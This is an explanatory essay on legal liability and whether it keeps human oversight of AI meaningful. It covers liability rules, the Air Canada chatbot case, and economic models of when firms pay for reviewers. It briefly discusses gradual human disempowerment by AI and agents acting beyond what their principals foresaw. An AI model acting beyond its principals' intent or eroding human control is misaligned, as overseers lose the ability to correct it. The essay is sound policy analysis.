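# Does Legal Liability Keep Human Oversight of AI Meaningful?

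## The argument that someone must always answer for an AI

Legal liability is the duty to answer in law for harm, usually by compensating the person who suffered it. Only a legal person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company, can owe that duty. An AI system is not a legal person. It has no property for a court to seize, and nobody can sue, fine or imprison it. Anyone harmed by an AI system must therefore bring the claim against the company that built it (the developer), the company or person that put it to use (the deployer), or an individual who was working with it at the time.

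Some people see in this a safeguard for human oversight, the supervision of AI systems by people who can step in. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. No one can sue or punish an AI system.
2. A person or a company must therefore answer for the harm it does.
3. Whoever has to answer will want control over the system.
4. Humans will therefore go on supervising AI.

A popular version of this argument is an image, apparently of an old IBM slide, which states that a computer can never be held accountable. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, the writer Andy Masley links the image's spread to the rise of AI. A similar idea affects how organisations use people. *Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), describes humans who take part in an automated process so that somebody is liable for it. The paper also reports a fear that people will delegate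 hard decisions to algorithms to avoid responsibility.

The argument is weakest where it moves from liability to human supervision, because the liable party is usually a company, which wants fewer and smaller claims. Human supervision may achieve this, but so may better testing, a narrower product, a disclaimer, insurance, or dropping the system. The earlier steps also have gaps, which are easier to see under particular liability rules.

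### Five liability rules and one harmful answer

Suppose a chain of hardware shops buys an AI agent from a developer and uses it on its website to answer customers' questions and place orders for them. A customer asks whether a certain gas heater is safe to run overnight in a closed bedroom. The agent says it is, and the customer ends up in hospital with carbon monoxide poisoning. The chain had assigned one employee to watch the agent's conversations, several hundred at a time.

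Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The customer would have to show that the chain owed a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused the injury. Most of the dispute would be about whether the chain took reasonable care, which might mean testing the agent on safety questions before launch, blocking it from answering them, or passing them to a trained employee. Negligence supports human supervision only to the extent that courts treat supervision as part of reasonable care. If a court were satisfied with testing and blocking, the chain would have no legal reason to pay for the employee.

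Under strict liability, the chain pays for harm no matter how careful it was. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, link this rule to prevention because it places the loss on an actor who could have taken measures against the harm. The chain then chooses the measures and has an incentive to pick the cheapest ones that work. If a filter that refuses all questions about gas appliances prevents as many injuries as a team of reviewers and costs less, strict liability gives the chain no reason to hire the team.

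Vicarious liability is an employer's or principal's liability for wrongs committed by those who act for it. If a shop assistant had carelessly given the same advice, the chain would be liable even if it had hired and trained the assistant faultlessly. The rule does not fit an AI agent well, because it requires someone to have committed a wrong, and software cannot do that in the legal sense. It better fits the employee who watched the conversations. If that employee carelessly let the answer through, the chain would be liable for the lapse, and the customer could blame a person.

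Product liability holds the maker or seller of a defective product responsible for the harm it causes, so it could apply to the developer. Custers and colleagues point out that a system can do damage while working exactly as its makers intended. Their example is a drone that lands itself to avoid a passenger aircraft and causes lesser damage in doing so. The developer of the hardware chain's agent could similarly argue that the model worked as a general-purpose model should, and that the chain should have restricted its use. The developer can change the model for every deployer at once, but it has no employee who could catch a single bad answer to a customer.

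Comparative fault lets a court divide responsibility for a single harm by percentage. Suppose the damages are $100,000, and the court finds the chain 60 percent at fault, the developer 30 percent, and the customer, who ignored a warning label, 10 percent. If each pays only its own share, the chain owes $60,000, the developer owes $30,000, and the customer bears the remaining $10,000. Each percentage point the chain can shift to someone else weakens its reason to take care.

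Custers and colleagues want more sharing of this kind. In their proposal, each actor is responsible in proportion to its influence, and someone who can spot a problem but not fix it still has a duty to report it. They suggest the law could presume every stakeholder liable unless that stakeholder proves it owed no duty of care. They concede that this might discourage innovation and would not close every gap.

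They sort the existing gaps into four types, all of which could arise over the heater. The customer may find nobody at fault, because the chain chose a reputable system and the developer never foresaw the question. The blame may fall on the employee at the screen merely for being nearest. The chain and the developer may accuse each other until the claim fails, or each may argue for whichever body of law suits it. Even a customer who wins may collect little if the company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay. So the fact that software cannot be held legally responsible does not mean that the right person will be, or that anyone will. The European Parliament's legal affairs committee suggested legal personhood for AI and robots, which would make the software itself answerable, but the European Commission never put the idea on its agenda.

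### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada tested some of these points in a dispute over a few hundred dollars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced rate for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept such requests after travel.

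Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on November 17. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but the airline did not pay the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, so he did not need to treat the software as an employee and apply vicarious liability. He found that the airline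 owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer and lost money. Air Canada objected that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

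The case supports the first half of the safeguard argument. No one sued the chatbot, and existing law was enough to hold the company responsible. Ira Parghi, a lawyer quoted in CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability*, called the reasoning very conventional. But the decision has limited weight. The tribunal does not set precedent, and Brent Arnold, another lawyer in the report, wondered what a higher court would do with a large sum at stake.

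The case offers the argument much less support on supervision. The Civil Resolution Tribunal did not say what reasonable care would have required or call for a person to review the chatbot's answers, and Air Canada did not tell it what kind of chatbot the airline ran. A year before the ruling, the airline planned to edit the software. After the ruling, the chatbot appeared to be disabled on the airline's website, according to an Ars Technica report reproduced on downes.ca, but this does not establish why. If liability was the reason, the airline lowered its risk by withdrawing the tool, which spares customers bad answers but involves no human supervisor.

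The lawyers in the CTV News report mentioned other ways for companies to limit their liability. Parghi thought that bots might have to avoid subjects that are too complicated or depend too much on discretion. Arnold said that a company wanting to avoid liability would need a highly visible disclaimer of responsibility for what its chatbot tells people, and doubted that customers would then have much use for the chatbot. Keeping the bot off difficult subjects would at least prevent some harm, whereas a disclaimer would reduce the company's liability without making the answers more reliable.

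### Meaningful and nominal oversight

A company may respond to liability by appointing a person to watch its AI. This oversight is meaningful if the person has the time, information, skill and authority to notice an error and stop it, and uses them. It is nominal if the person is formally in charge but cannot, or does not, check what the system does. The hardware chain's employee has several hundred conversations to watch and so lacks the time. Halving that number would not help much if the employee knew nothing about gas heaters or could not stop a reply.

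Some lawmakers already use similar tests. Crootof and colleagues cite a Colorado statute on government use of facial recognition, which defines meaningful review as review by trained people with authority to alter the decision. They also cite European data protection guidance that calls for someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision" and rejects a token gesture. Neither test includes time. Crootof and colleagues include it when they discuss whom it is fair to blame, saying that a human with the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision might legitimately bear responsibility for it.

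They also list nine reasons why a policymaker might want a human in an automated process, and one person can serve several of them at once:

- Corrective: the human catches factual errors, adjusts for unusual circumstances or counters bias.
- Resilience: the human takes over, or shuts the system down, when it fails.
- Justificatory: the human gives reasons for a decision, which can make it easier to accept or contest.
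- Dignitary: a person with an important matter at stake deals with another person.
- Accountability: the human bears the liability or the censure.
- Stand-in: the human's presence is proof that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.
- Friction: the human slows the process down.
- "Warm body": the human keeps a job.
- Interface: the human helps customers or patients to use the system.

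These roles make different demands. Crootof and colleagues observe that a person meant to correct errors must be able to change the result, while a person meant to justify decisions needs insight into them but no power to alter them. A "liability sponge", a term they take from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang, is a human who absorbs legal and moral blame, and may only need to be present, even without any power. A company can therefore have someone to hold accountable but no one able to correct errors. Elish's related term "moral crumple zone" describes a human who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had little control.

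Liability can make that arrangement attractive. Crootof and colleagues argue that as long as the law blames the human on the spot, designers have a reason to put one there, whether or not that person can effectively change the outcome. In their example of medical diagnosis, a physician who follows an algorithm's wrong suggestion is more likely to be liable than the developer, although the law is still unsettled. This encourages developers to build tools that advise physicians rather than tools that diagnose alone. One of the few exceptions, a system called IDx-DR, makes each diagnosis without a clinician's supervision. It is covered by malpractice insurance for that reason, so someone still answers for the AI.

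The same rules could also reduce people's role. Crootof and colleagues describe a concern raised by Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau that once medical systems perform well enough, following them will become the legal standard of care. A physician who overrode the machine and turned out to be wrong would then be liable for the override. Physicians would stay in the process, but they would defer more and their skills would fade.

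However, legal pressure has sometimes brought humans back into decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a system called MIDAS that identified people as fraudsters and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. Crootof and colleagues recount that an audit later found 93 percent of these findings were wrong, compared with 44 percent where a human had reviewed the case. After a class action, the state committed to involving a human in every fraud determination. The safeguard argument predicts this sequence of harm, a lawsuit, and then more supervision. The comparison of error rates is rough, since the cases that went to reviewers may have differed from the rest, and a 44 percent error rate still reflects very poor oversight. Still, it suggests that reviewers in an ordinary agency can catch many errors that a machine would let through.

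### Competing expectations about human control

The disagreement over liability is part of a wider one about whether people will stay in control of AI. In Masley's view, the purpose of accountability is better behaviour. Nobody can shame a computer, but Masley considers social punishment a clumsy way to improve behaviour and thinks software allows more direct ones. When a large company's application does harm, outsiders can identify the company and put pressure on it, and the company can monitor and reprogram the application. A human driver who runs over a pet may speed away. On this view, accountability for software can be strong without a person supervising each decision, because the company corrects the system for everyone afterwards. The argument is about applications run by big corporations, and its strength depends on the company finding a lasting fix. One reader commented on the post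 that engineers cannot identify which line of such a program caused a decision, which makes it hard to be confident in any fix.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect people to keep control. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet, and predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling it. They expect this to come mostly from market forces, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to reinforce the effect. Where companies can push the costs of poor safety onto others, they expect competition to lower safety standards until regulation makes the companies bear those costs, and they count liability among the available tools. Their optimism depends on AI systems not becoming meaningfully more capable than people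 who work with AI assistance.

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of requiring a human to approve every action. They write that such approval destroys much of the benefit of automation, so either it becomes a rubber stamp or the system that requires it loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a human when a system departs from expected behaviour, fail-safes, strict limits on what a system can access, and designs that make actions reversible. Some of these would pass the test for meaningful oversight. If the hardware chain's software flagged every question about gas, and a trained employee had time to read the flagged questions and could hold back the reply, the employee would have real control over the dangerous cases without seeing the thousands of questions about paint. A circuit breaker that stops the agent automatically also makes customers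 safer, but no human exercises judgement when it trips.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a bleaker forecast in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because they depend on human labour and thought. As AI replaces both, they expect people to lose that influence, even if no AI system ever seizes power and each improvement is small. Competition drives the process, because AI systems will come to make better and faster business decisions, and companies that keep strict human oversight will probably fall behind those that hand over control. They add that close oversight may fail even where companies attempt it, because AI labour will be too fast, large and complex for humans to follow. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this account and in one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and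 notes that such scenarios share the assumption that technical progress continues without interruption while human power declines.

Between January and March 2020, YouTube removed more than 6.1 million videos for breaking its rules, and automated flagging accounted for 5,711,586 of them, according to Crootof and colleagues. They judge that using human moderators would be prohibitively expensive. American law also generally protects platforms from liability for taking down lawful content, so a wrongful removal cost YouTube little. The figures show how much YouTube relied on automation when supervision was expensive and liability was generally absent, but not what it would have done had it owed damages for each mistake.

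Narayanan and Kapoor, like Kulveit and colleagues, expect a company that checks everything by hand to lose to one that does not. They differ over the company that supervises too little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect its errors to damage its business, and regulators to act where that damage is not enough of a deterrent. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become so good that supervising it puts a company at a disadvantage. Liability could favour the careful company, but only if its careless rival expects to pay more in damages than it saves on staff. The hardware chain would gain from hiring a reviewer able to catch the answer about the heater only if the reviewer cost less than the claims they would prevent and was better value than a filter that blocks the question.

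## Economic models of when liability pays for supervision

The hardware chain can partly calculate whether it should pay for a reviewer. Let *p* be the probability that an answer from the agent is harmful, *d* the share of harmful answers that the reviewer catches, and *L* the loss from each harmful answer that gets through. If the chain must pay for the whole loss, each review saves it *p* × *d* × *L* on average.

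Suppose that 1 percent of the agent's answers about heating are harmful, that the reviewer catches half of them, and that each one the reviewer misses costs $20,000. Reviewing an answer is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $100. If each review costs $15, the chain will hire the reviewer. If the developer then improves the model until only 0.01 percent of answers are harmful, a review is worth $1, and the chain will not keep the reviewer. Review breaks even when 0.15 percent of answers are harmful.

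The chain is fully liable in both cases, and the reviewer loses the job because the model got better. On the economic view of liability, this is the right result, since $15 of work now prevents only $1 of harm. Full liability can therefore lead companies to stop using human reviewers as AI systems improve.

### When review is worth its cost

Other precautions reduce the value of review. A filter that costs $1 per answer and stops 90 percent of the harmful ones saves the chain $180 per answer at the original error rate of 1 percent. With the filter in place, only 0.1 percent of all answers are harmful ones that get through, so a review is worth $10. The chain buys the filter and doesn't hire the reviewer, who would have been worth hiring without the filter.

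Better AI may also make reviewers less effective. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how much AI output people can check, points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. It also cites Bastani and Cachon's result that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. If the chain's reviewer caught only 20 percent of harmful answers once these became rare, each review would be worth 40 cents, and an attentive reviewer might by then cost more than $15.

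*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise concludes that checking stops once its cost exceeds its benefit. It also predicts that the supply of competent checkers will shrink, because people learn to check expert work by doing junior work, which companies automate first. The paper warns against using one AI to check another, because systems with similar designs tend to make the same mistakes. If the chain's filter missed the same mistakes the agent makes, it would stop fewer than 90 percent of the harmful answers, and the chain might not find out until somebody was hurt.

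The change can be abrupt. In the arithmetic above, the chain has every answer reviewed at an error rate of 0.16 percent and none at 0.14 percent. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI, but then bears the cost of running the AI, checking its output, and redoing the task whenever the check finds an error. The paper finds that abrupt shifts in behaviour are a general feature of such arrangements when checking is costly.

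A company may also drop its reviewers while total harm is growing. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the value of checking each application falls by half even though harmful approvals rise by 50%.

Human review is more likely to last where a single error can be disastrous. At an error rate of 0.01 percent, a $15 review pays for itself once the loss exceeds $300,000, and if the loss is $20 million, each review is worth $1,000. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues on similar grounds that professional liability and regulation will keep documented human review in place even when AI is 98 or 99 percent accurate. But 99 percent accuracy still means an error rate of 1 percent, and at that rate review paid for itself with a loss of only $20,000. Review is harder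 to justify when a system is 99.99 percent accurate and its errors are only moderately expensive.

A company may not have enough assets or insurance to pay for a very large loss. It may also have little idea of *p*. If it has never seen a particular disaster, it has no record from which to estimate the probability and may treat it as zero.

A company can also have its reviewers check only the answers most likely to be wrong. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools for regulated companies, the share of output that a person still has to inspect is what matters commercially. Reviewers start with the answers in which the tool states the least confidence. Suppose the chain's agent makes harmful errors at an average rate of 0.01 percent, but half of them fall among the 1 percent of answers it marks as uncertain. The error rate within that group is 0.5 percent, so reviewing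 one of its answers is worth $50. The reviewer then has fewer answers to check and a real chance to stop the errors most worth stopping.

This depends on the tool giving a useful signal. *The Checking Problem* notes that if a tool doesn't state its confidence, the reviewer has nothing to sort by. Average scores can also mislead a company about which tasks need a reviewer. One open-weights model in the study scored 0.927 across all the tasks but 0.319 on reconciling financial statements. A manager who relied on the overall score might remove the reviewer from reconciliation, the task that most needed one.

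### Negligence and strict liability as reasons to supervise

American courts often use the Learned Hand test to decide whether someone took reasonable care. The test, from the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*, treats failing to take a precaution as negligent if the burden of the precaution, *B*, is less than the expected harm, *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. Because a reviewer catches only some errors, the fair comparison for the hardware chain is between the $15 cost of review and *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the error rate and *d* the share of errors the reviewer catches. By this test, doing without a reviewer is negligent at an error rate of 1 percent but acceptable at 0.01 percent.

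Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reads the test as an upper limit on how much supervision a deployer owes. He writes that checking every output by hand could prevent almost all harm but would remove much of the reason for using the AI. So if courts knew *p*, *d* and *L*, a negligence rule would support the same amount of review as strict liability.

Courts rarely know *d*. They can see that a company employed a reviewer, wrote a procedure and kept a log, but it is much harder to find out how many errors the reviewer would have caught. Suppose that the chain would lose 80 percent of negligence cases if it had no reviewer, but only 5 percent if it could produce a record of human review. Suppose also that the court cannot tell a real reviewer, who costs $15 per answer and catches half the errors, from a nominal one who costs $2 and catches none. At an error rate of 1 percent and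 a loss of $20,000, the chain's expected costs per answer are:

| Choice | Cost of review | Damages under negligence | Total under negligence | Damages under strict liability | Total under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | $0 | $160 | $160 | $200 | $200 |
| Nominal reviewer | $2 | $10 | $12 | $200 | $202 |
| Real reviewer | $15 | $5 | $20 | $100 | $115 |

Under negligence, the nominal reviewer is the most cost-effective choice, even though customers are as likely to be hurt as they would be with no reviewer. Under strict liability, the $2 spent on a nominal reviewer is wasted, because only reducing harm lowers the damages. The percentages are invented, and the result would change if courts asked for evidence of the catch rate, such as how many deliberately planted errors the reviewer catches. But the incentive towards nominal oversight exists wherever a record of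 review is cheaper than effective review and nearly as persuasive.

The requirement to prove causation weakens negligence liability further. As Herbosch explains, an injured person generally has to show that the breach of duty more likely than not caused the harm. A catch rate of exactly half does not meet that standard, so the chain could argue that it owes nothing for skipping a review. Some courts in medical cases instead compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome. Under that approach, the customer would recover half of the $20,000, and the chain's expected liability for skipping the review would return to $100 per answer, equal to the value of the review.

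Herbosch would also slightly relax the standard of care for deployers who oversee routine, repetitive AI work, because people are bad at sustained monitoring and stop responding to frequent warnings. That seems fair to the person doing the monitoring, but applying it to a company could excuse the employer for the consequences of designing the job badly.

Strict liability has the advantage that nobody needs to tell the company which precautions to take. Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that courts lack the information to set good standards for complex machines. For example, a court would struggle to decide whether a car's sensors should detect black ice. A strictly liable manufacturer has a financial reason to make every safety improvement that costs less than the harm it prevents, including those that no court would think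 of.

Negligence and strict liability also differ in how much they discourage use of the AI. Wagner's *Double Liability for Autonomous Verhicles?* summarises a 1980 paper in which Shavell argued that both rules lead people to take due care, but only strict liability influences how much of a risky activity they do. With an error rate of 0.01 percent and no reviewer, the chain's agent still causes $2 of expected harm per answer. A chain that has met the negligence standard pays none of this and can expand the service freely, while a strictly liable chain would withdraw the agent from questions that earn it less than $2 each.

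Product liability often works more like negligence than strict liability. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a drift in American law towards a negligence standard for defects in design or warnings, where the injured person must show that the manufacturer failed to use a reasonable alternative design or give an adequate warning. Herbosch counts an interface that makes human oversight easier as a possible alternative design. A developer could therefore be liable for giving reviewers a poor tool, although a clear warning to deployers might protect the developer.

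*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, divides the cases differently, on non-economic grounds. It argues that handing the care of other people to a machine is a wrong in itself, even when the machine is efficient and safe. It would apply negligence where AI assists a human who keeps control, and strict liability where AI replaces the human. This would give a company a reason to keep a person formally in control, since doing so could move it to the more lenient negligence rule. Courts would need to determine whether the person really had control, so the difficulty of measuring *d* would remain.

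A company could also promise to pay heavily if its oversight fails. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) observes that a reviewer's ability to override an AI can't be seen in the output and decays when the AI is good. In his formal model, a provider can prove that it has preserved this ability only by accepting liability that depends on the outcome. The promise would be too expensive for providers with sham oversight only if courts enforce large enough penalties. Courts judge such a penalty by the legitimate interest it protects, and that interest exists only if the market already distinguishes good providers from bad ones. The model can therefore have more than one stable state, and in some of them nobody can credibly sell effective oversight.

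### Htin's redefined duty of care

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, objects that the Hand test fails when the law requires a task that no human can perform. One of his examples is a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from patterns in pixels that doctors cannot see. The doctor cannot verify the result however much is spent, so *B* approaches infinity. If a statute still requires the doctor to oversee the system, a breach is inevitable and the doctor takes the blame. Yet a court that applies the Hand test literally might find nobody negligent, because no feasible precaution was available. In the earlier calculation, *d* is close to zero, and more hours of review do not raise it.

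Htin's remedy is to replace the vague duty to oversee with three more specific duties:

- Deployers would have to design the human's job around what people can do. A judge might write down reasons for a sentence before seeing the AI's risk score, software might show when a case lies outside the model's training data, and staff might practise responding to failures.
- Developers would have to show that their systems are robust. An unexplained harm would create a presumption of negligence, which the developer could rebut by proving that it followed a recognised standard for managing risk.
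- Both would have to monitor systems after release and report failures. Developers would also have to fix known faults, and the reports would help courts estimate the probability of harm.

The duty on deployers suits meaningful oversight well, because the court would examine the conditions that let a reviewer catch errors. The duty on developers could bring back the paperwork problem, because Htin would treat compliance with any widely recognised standard as initial evidence of reasonable care, and a company can follow a documented process without making its product much easier to supervise.

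He prefers this to strict liability, which he thinks would discourage innovation, expose open-source developers to claims over other people's misuse, and work poorly for systems that change after release. These concerns are stronger for a developer whose model is adapted by thousands of strangers than for the hardware chain, which chose the agent, decided which questions it could answer and earned money from it.

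### The value of having an outsider to blame

Comparative fault makes review less valuable to the company because it no longer expects to pay the full loss. If the hardware chain expects to pay 60 percent of any damages, a review that prevents $100 of harm saves it only $60. At 10 percent, the review saves it $10, which is less than the $15 the review costs, so the chain drops the reviewer even though each review still prevents $100 of harm.

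Under the same rule, a supervisor who catches no errors can still reduce a company's damages, provided the supervisor is not an employee. Suppose the chain hires an outside contractor to monitor the agent, the contractor catches nothing, and a court assigns the contractor 40 percent of the fault. At the original error rate, the chain's expected damages fall from $200 to $120 per answer, but its customers are no safer. Assigning fault to a customer who ignored a warning, or to the driver of a partly automated car, can reduce a company's damages in the same way. Herbosch notes that Tesla used the driver's negligence as a defence after an accident involving such a car, and he warns against rewarding developers for designs that emphasise a deployer's carelessness instead of preventing harm.

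Vicarious liability removes much of this benefit when the supervisor is an employee. The chain is liable for its employees' lapses, so it cannot reduce the damages it owes the customer by blaming its staff. It therefore has a reason to give them enough time and training. However, it can still dismiss the reviewer, and individuals can still face criminal charges. Vicarious liability may also encourage companies to move supervision to contractors or users.

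The argument for dividing fault is that several parties may each be able to prevent the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economic principle that a party facing no liability will invest too little in prevention. It criticizes the current arrangement, in which the human who approves the last step is exposed to liability but the designer of the faulty memory or retrieval component that caused the error is not. A court could correct this by assigning more fault to the designer. Dividing fault helps oversight if each party's share reflects its power to prevent the harm, but damages oversight if fault goes to whoever happened to be watching.

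*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes such a test. When a human and an AI worked together, it divides fault according to whether conditions allowed meaningful human judgment. A contractor with several hundred conversations to watch would then bear little blame, and the chain would gain little by hiring one. The test needs records from which a court can reconstruct what happened, and the paper acknowledges that strict liability compensates victims better where those records do not exist.

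Herbosch would make developers strictly liable, with exceptions for harm that results from a deployer's informed choice and for systems with large benefits to the public. Deployers would remain liable for negligence, with a duty of care that grows with their knowledge of the system. He expects this to encourage developers to explain their systems better, since an explanation lets a reviewer prevent more harm with the same effort. But a developer could use detailed warnings to shift liability to the deployer, even if the deployer couldn't act on them.

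Companies already have a reason to prepare for such disputes. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a California statute appears to reject the idea that an AI's autonomy breaks the chain of accountability. The statute preserves comparative fault as a defence, so the law firm considers it relevant for companies to document their own and others' responsibilities. These documents can clarify who must supervise the AI, but they can also identify someone to blame.

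### Treating AI agents as employees

One way to close these gaps would be to treat an AI agent as an employee, so that its deployer is liable for its mistakes. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in a post reproduced in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, compares AI agents with human writers and doctors. If companies were liable for human mistakes but not for an AI's, they would have a reason to replace people even where the AI was no better. If each mistake caused a $20,000 loss and both people and the AI erred in 1 percent of decisions, automating would save a company an average of $200 in liability per decision.

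Equal liability removes that distortion but does not require anyone to supervise the AI, so the company would still compare the cost of a reviewer with *p* × *d* × *L*. The analogy is also imperfect, because a court would have to decide what counts as a wrong by software, perhaps by asking whether a careful human would have given the same answer. Herbosch considers talk of vicarious liability for AI agents misplaced, because current law treats them as tools and their autonomy is still limited. He would instead judge the deployer's own decision to rely on the agent.

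Some of the economic reasoning behind vicarious liability carries over to AI agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) cites a 1984 article by Sykes, which argued that making principals liable leads them to take the right precautions. The hardware chain can restrict its agent or switch it off, much as it can train or dismiss a shop assistant. But the assistant also has personal reasons to be careful, whereas *AI Agents are not ready* argues that liability cannot deter an AI agent. It also argues that the agent's behaviour depends jointly on those who train, host, adapt and use it. An employee normally takes instructions from one employer, but the hardware chain may have no control over a change the developer makes to its agent overnight. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, finds current agency law inadequate for these other parties' influence, but would adapt it rather than abandon it.

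*How to Count AIs* goes further and argues that the law will need to hold AI agents themselves accountable, because their goals may lead them to act in ways their principals did not foresee. Its proposal depends on identifying separate agents with stable goals that legal incentives could influence. If *AI Agents are not ready* is right about deterrence, sanctions would not deter today's agents, and reducing their principals' liability in exchange would weaken the only effective incentive.

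Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, identify a more immediate danger. In their example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI creates more agents that copy copyrighted material on a large scale. Vicarious liability for copyright infringement requires the right and ability to supervise the infringer, so a user who could not supervise the agents may escape it. This rule would reward companies for giving up control. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to treat the AI's goals, its capacity to predict consequences and its safety features as evidence of the choices made by developers, deployers and users. If a company left out the means to intervene, that would count against it.

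### Shavell's model of driverless cars

Even strict liability can fail to increase care where the people who cause accidents also suffer from them. Shavell models a future in which all vehicles are autonomous, unlike today's driverless taxis, which share the road with human drivers. In the model, two cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000. With no liability, each owner bears only their own loss. Under ordinary strict liability, each pays the other $25,000. Both are still $25,000 worse off, so liability has not changed their incentives.

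In one of Shavell's examples, A can spend $1,000 on a safer car, which reduces the expected number of accidents by 0.025. This saves society $1,250 but saves A only $625, so A does not buy the safer car. Making manufacturers liable does not help, because they pass their expected payments on to owners through a fee per mile travelled, while owners are compensated for their own losses. A negligence rule for manufacturers would produce safe enough cars in the model, but people would generally still not travel the right number of miles.

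Shavell proposes that each owner or manufacturer pay damages to the state. A then bears its own $25,000 loss and pays another $25,000 for B's, so A considers the full $50,000 when making its decision. Victims would rely on their own insurance for compensation. The two owners would gain by hiding the accident, so the scheme depends on electronic systems to report it.

The result applies less well to the heater case, because the customer suffers the injury and the chain does not. Shavell suggests that where injurers and victims are different people, ordinary strict liability, with a defence for the victim's own negligence, may work tolerably well. His model is more relevant to two companies whose AI agents deal with each other and can each cause losses to both. In that case, making each company compensate the other might add little to either's reason to supervise. The model covers safe design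 and the amount of travel, but its cars have no drivers, so it cannot show whether a human supervisor would make them safer.

### The assumptions behind the numbers

All these calculations simplify how companies and courts behave. Shavell assumes that buyers know how safe each vehicle is, that manufacturers compete, and that people treat a 10 percent chance of losing $10,000 like a certain loss of $1,000. The review calculation assumes that the chain knows its error rate and that every injured customer recovers the full loss. If only one in ten recovered it, a review worth $100 to the chain would be worth only $10, and the chain would dismiss the reviewer even though the AI had not improved.

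The catch rate, or the share of errors a reviewer catches, is the least certain number in these models. Any assumed value, such as half, has to be checked by observing real reviewers. Kolt (2026), in an article on governing AI agents, doubts that incentives and monitoring will work well for systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. If he is right, even a company that wants effective supervision may be unable to buy it.

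*L* also includes only losses that somebody can claim for. A person may value an explanation from another human, and a society may want to keep people who know how to run its hospitals and power grids without AI. The chain's expected damages include neither of these interests, so a company can correctly calculate that it no longer needs its reviewers even though the public still has reasons to want them.

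## Economic models of how firms escape the full cost of harm

If a court orders a company to pay $100 million, but the company has only $10 million in assets and no insurance, the people it injured will collect at most $10 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this limit affects an injurer's choices before any accident happens.

Suppose a company with $10 million in assets uses an AI agent to run the pumps and valves at a chemical storage site. Each year the agent has a 2 percent chance of making an error that releases toxic gas and causes $100 million of harm to people living nearby. The company could spend $400,000 a year to employ operators with enough time, skill and authority to stop the agent, which would cut the chance to 1 percent.

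The operators would prevent an average of $1 million of harm a year, well above their cost. But an accident costs the company $10 million whether the damages are $10 million or $100 million. To the company, the operators are worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000, so it doesn't hire them.

In a simple version of Shavell's model, a strictly liable company chooses the level of care *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*). Here *x* is also the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, *y* is the company's assets and *h* is the harm. Society's cost is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The two costs differ whenever the company's assets are smaller than the harm. The storage company would hire the operators once it had $40 million to lose, rather than the full $100 million, because 1 percent of $40 million equals their wages.

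The company also gains nothing by reducing the harm from an accident that would still bankrupt it. An emergency shut-off that halved the harm to $50 million would save society an average of $1 million a year but save the company nothing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, applies this reasoning to AI disasters in Noema. The company still pays in full for errors that cost less than $10 million, so it may watch the agent closely for spoiled deliveries but hardly at all for gas leaks.

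Shavell also finds that such companies take on too much risky business. Suppose the site earns $500,000 a year before accident costs. Without operators, it causes an average of $2 million of harm a year, and even with them, wages and harm total $1.4 million. The site should close, but the company expects to pay only $200,000 a year in damages, so it keeps the site open.

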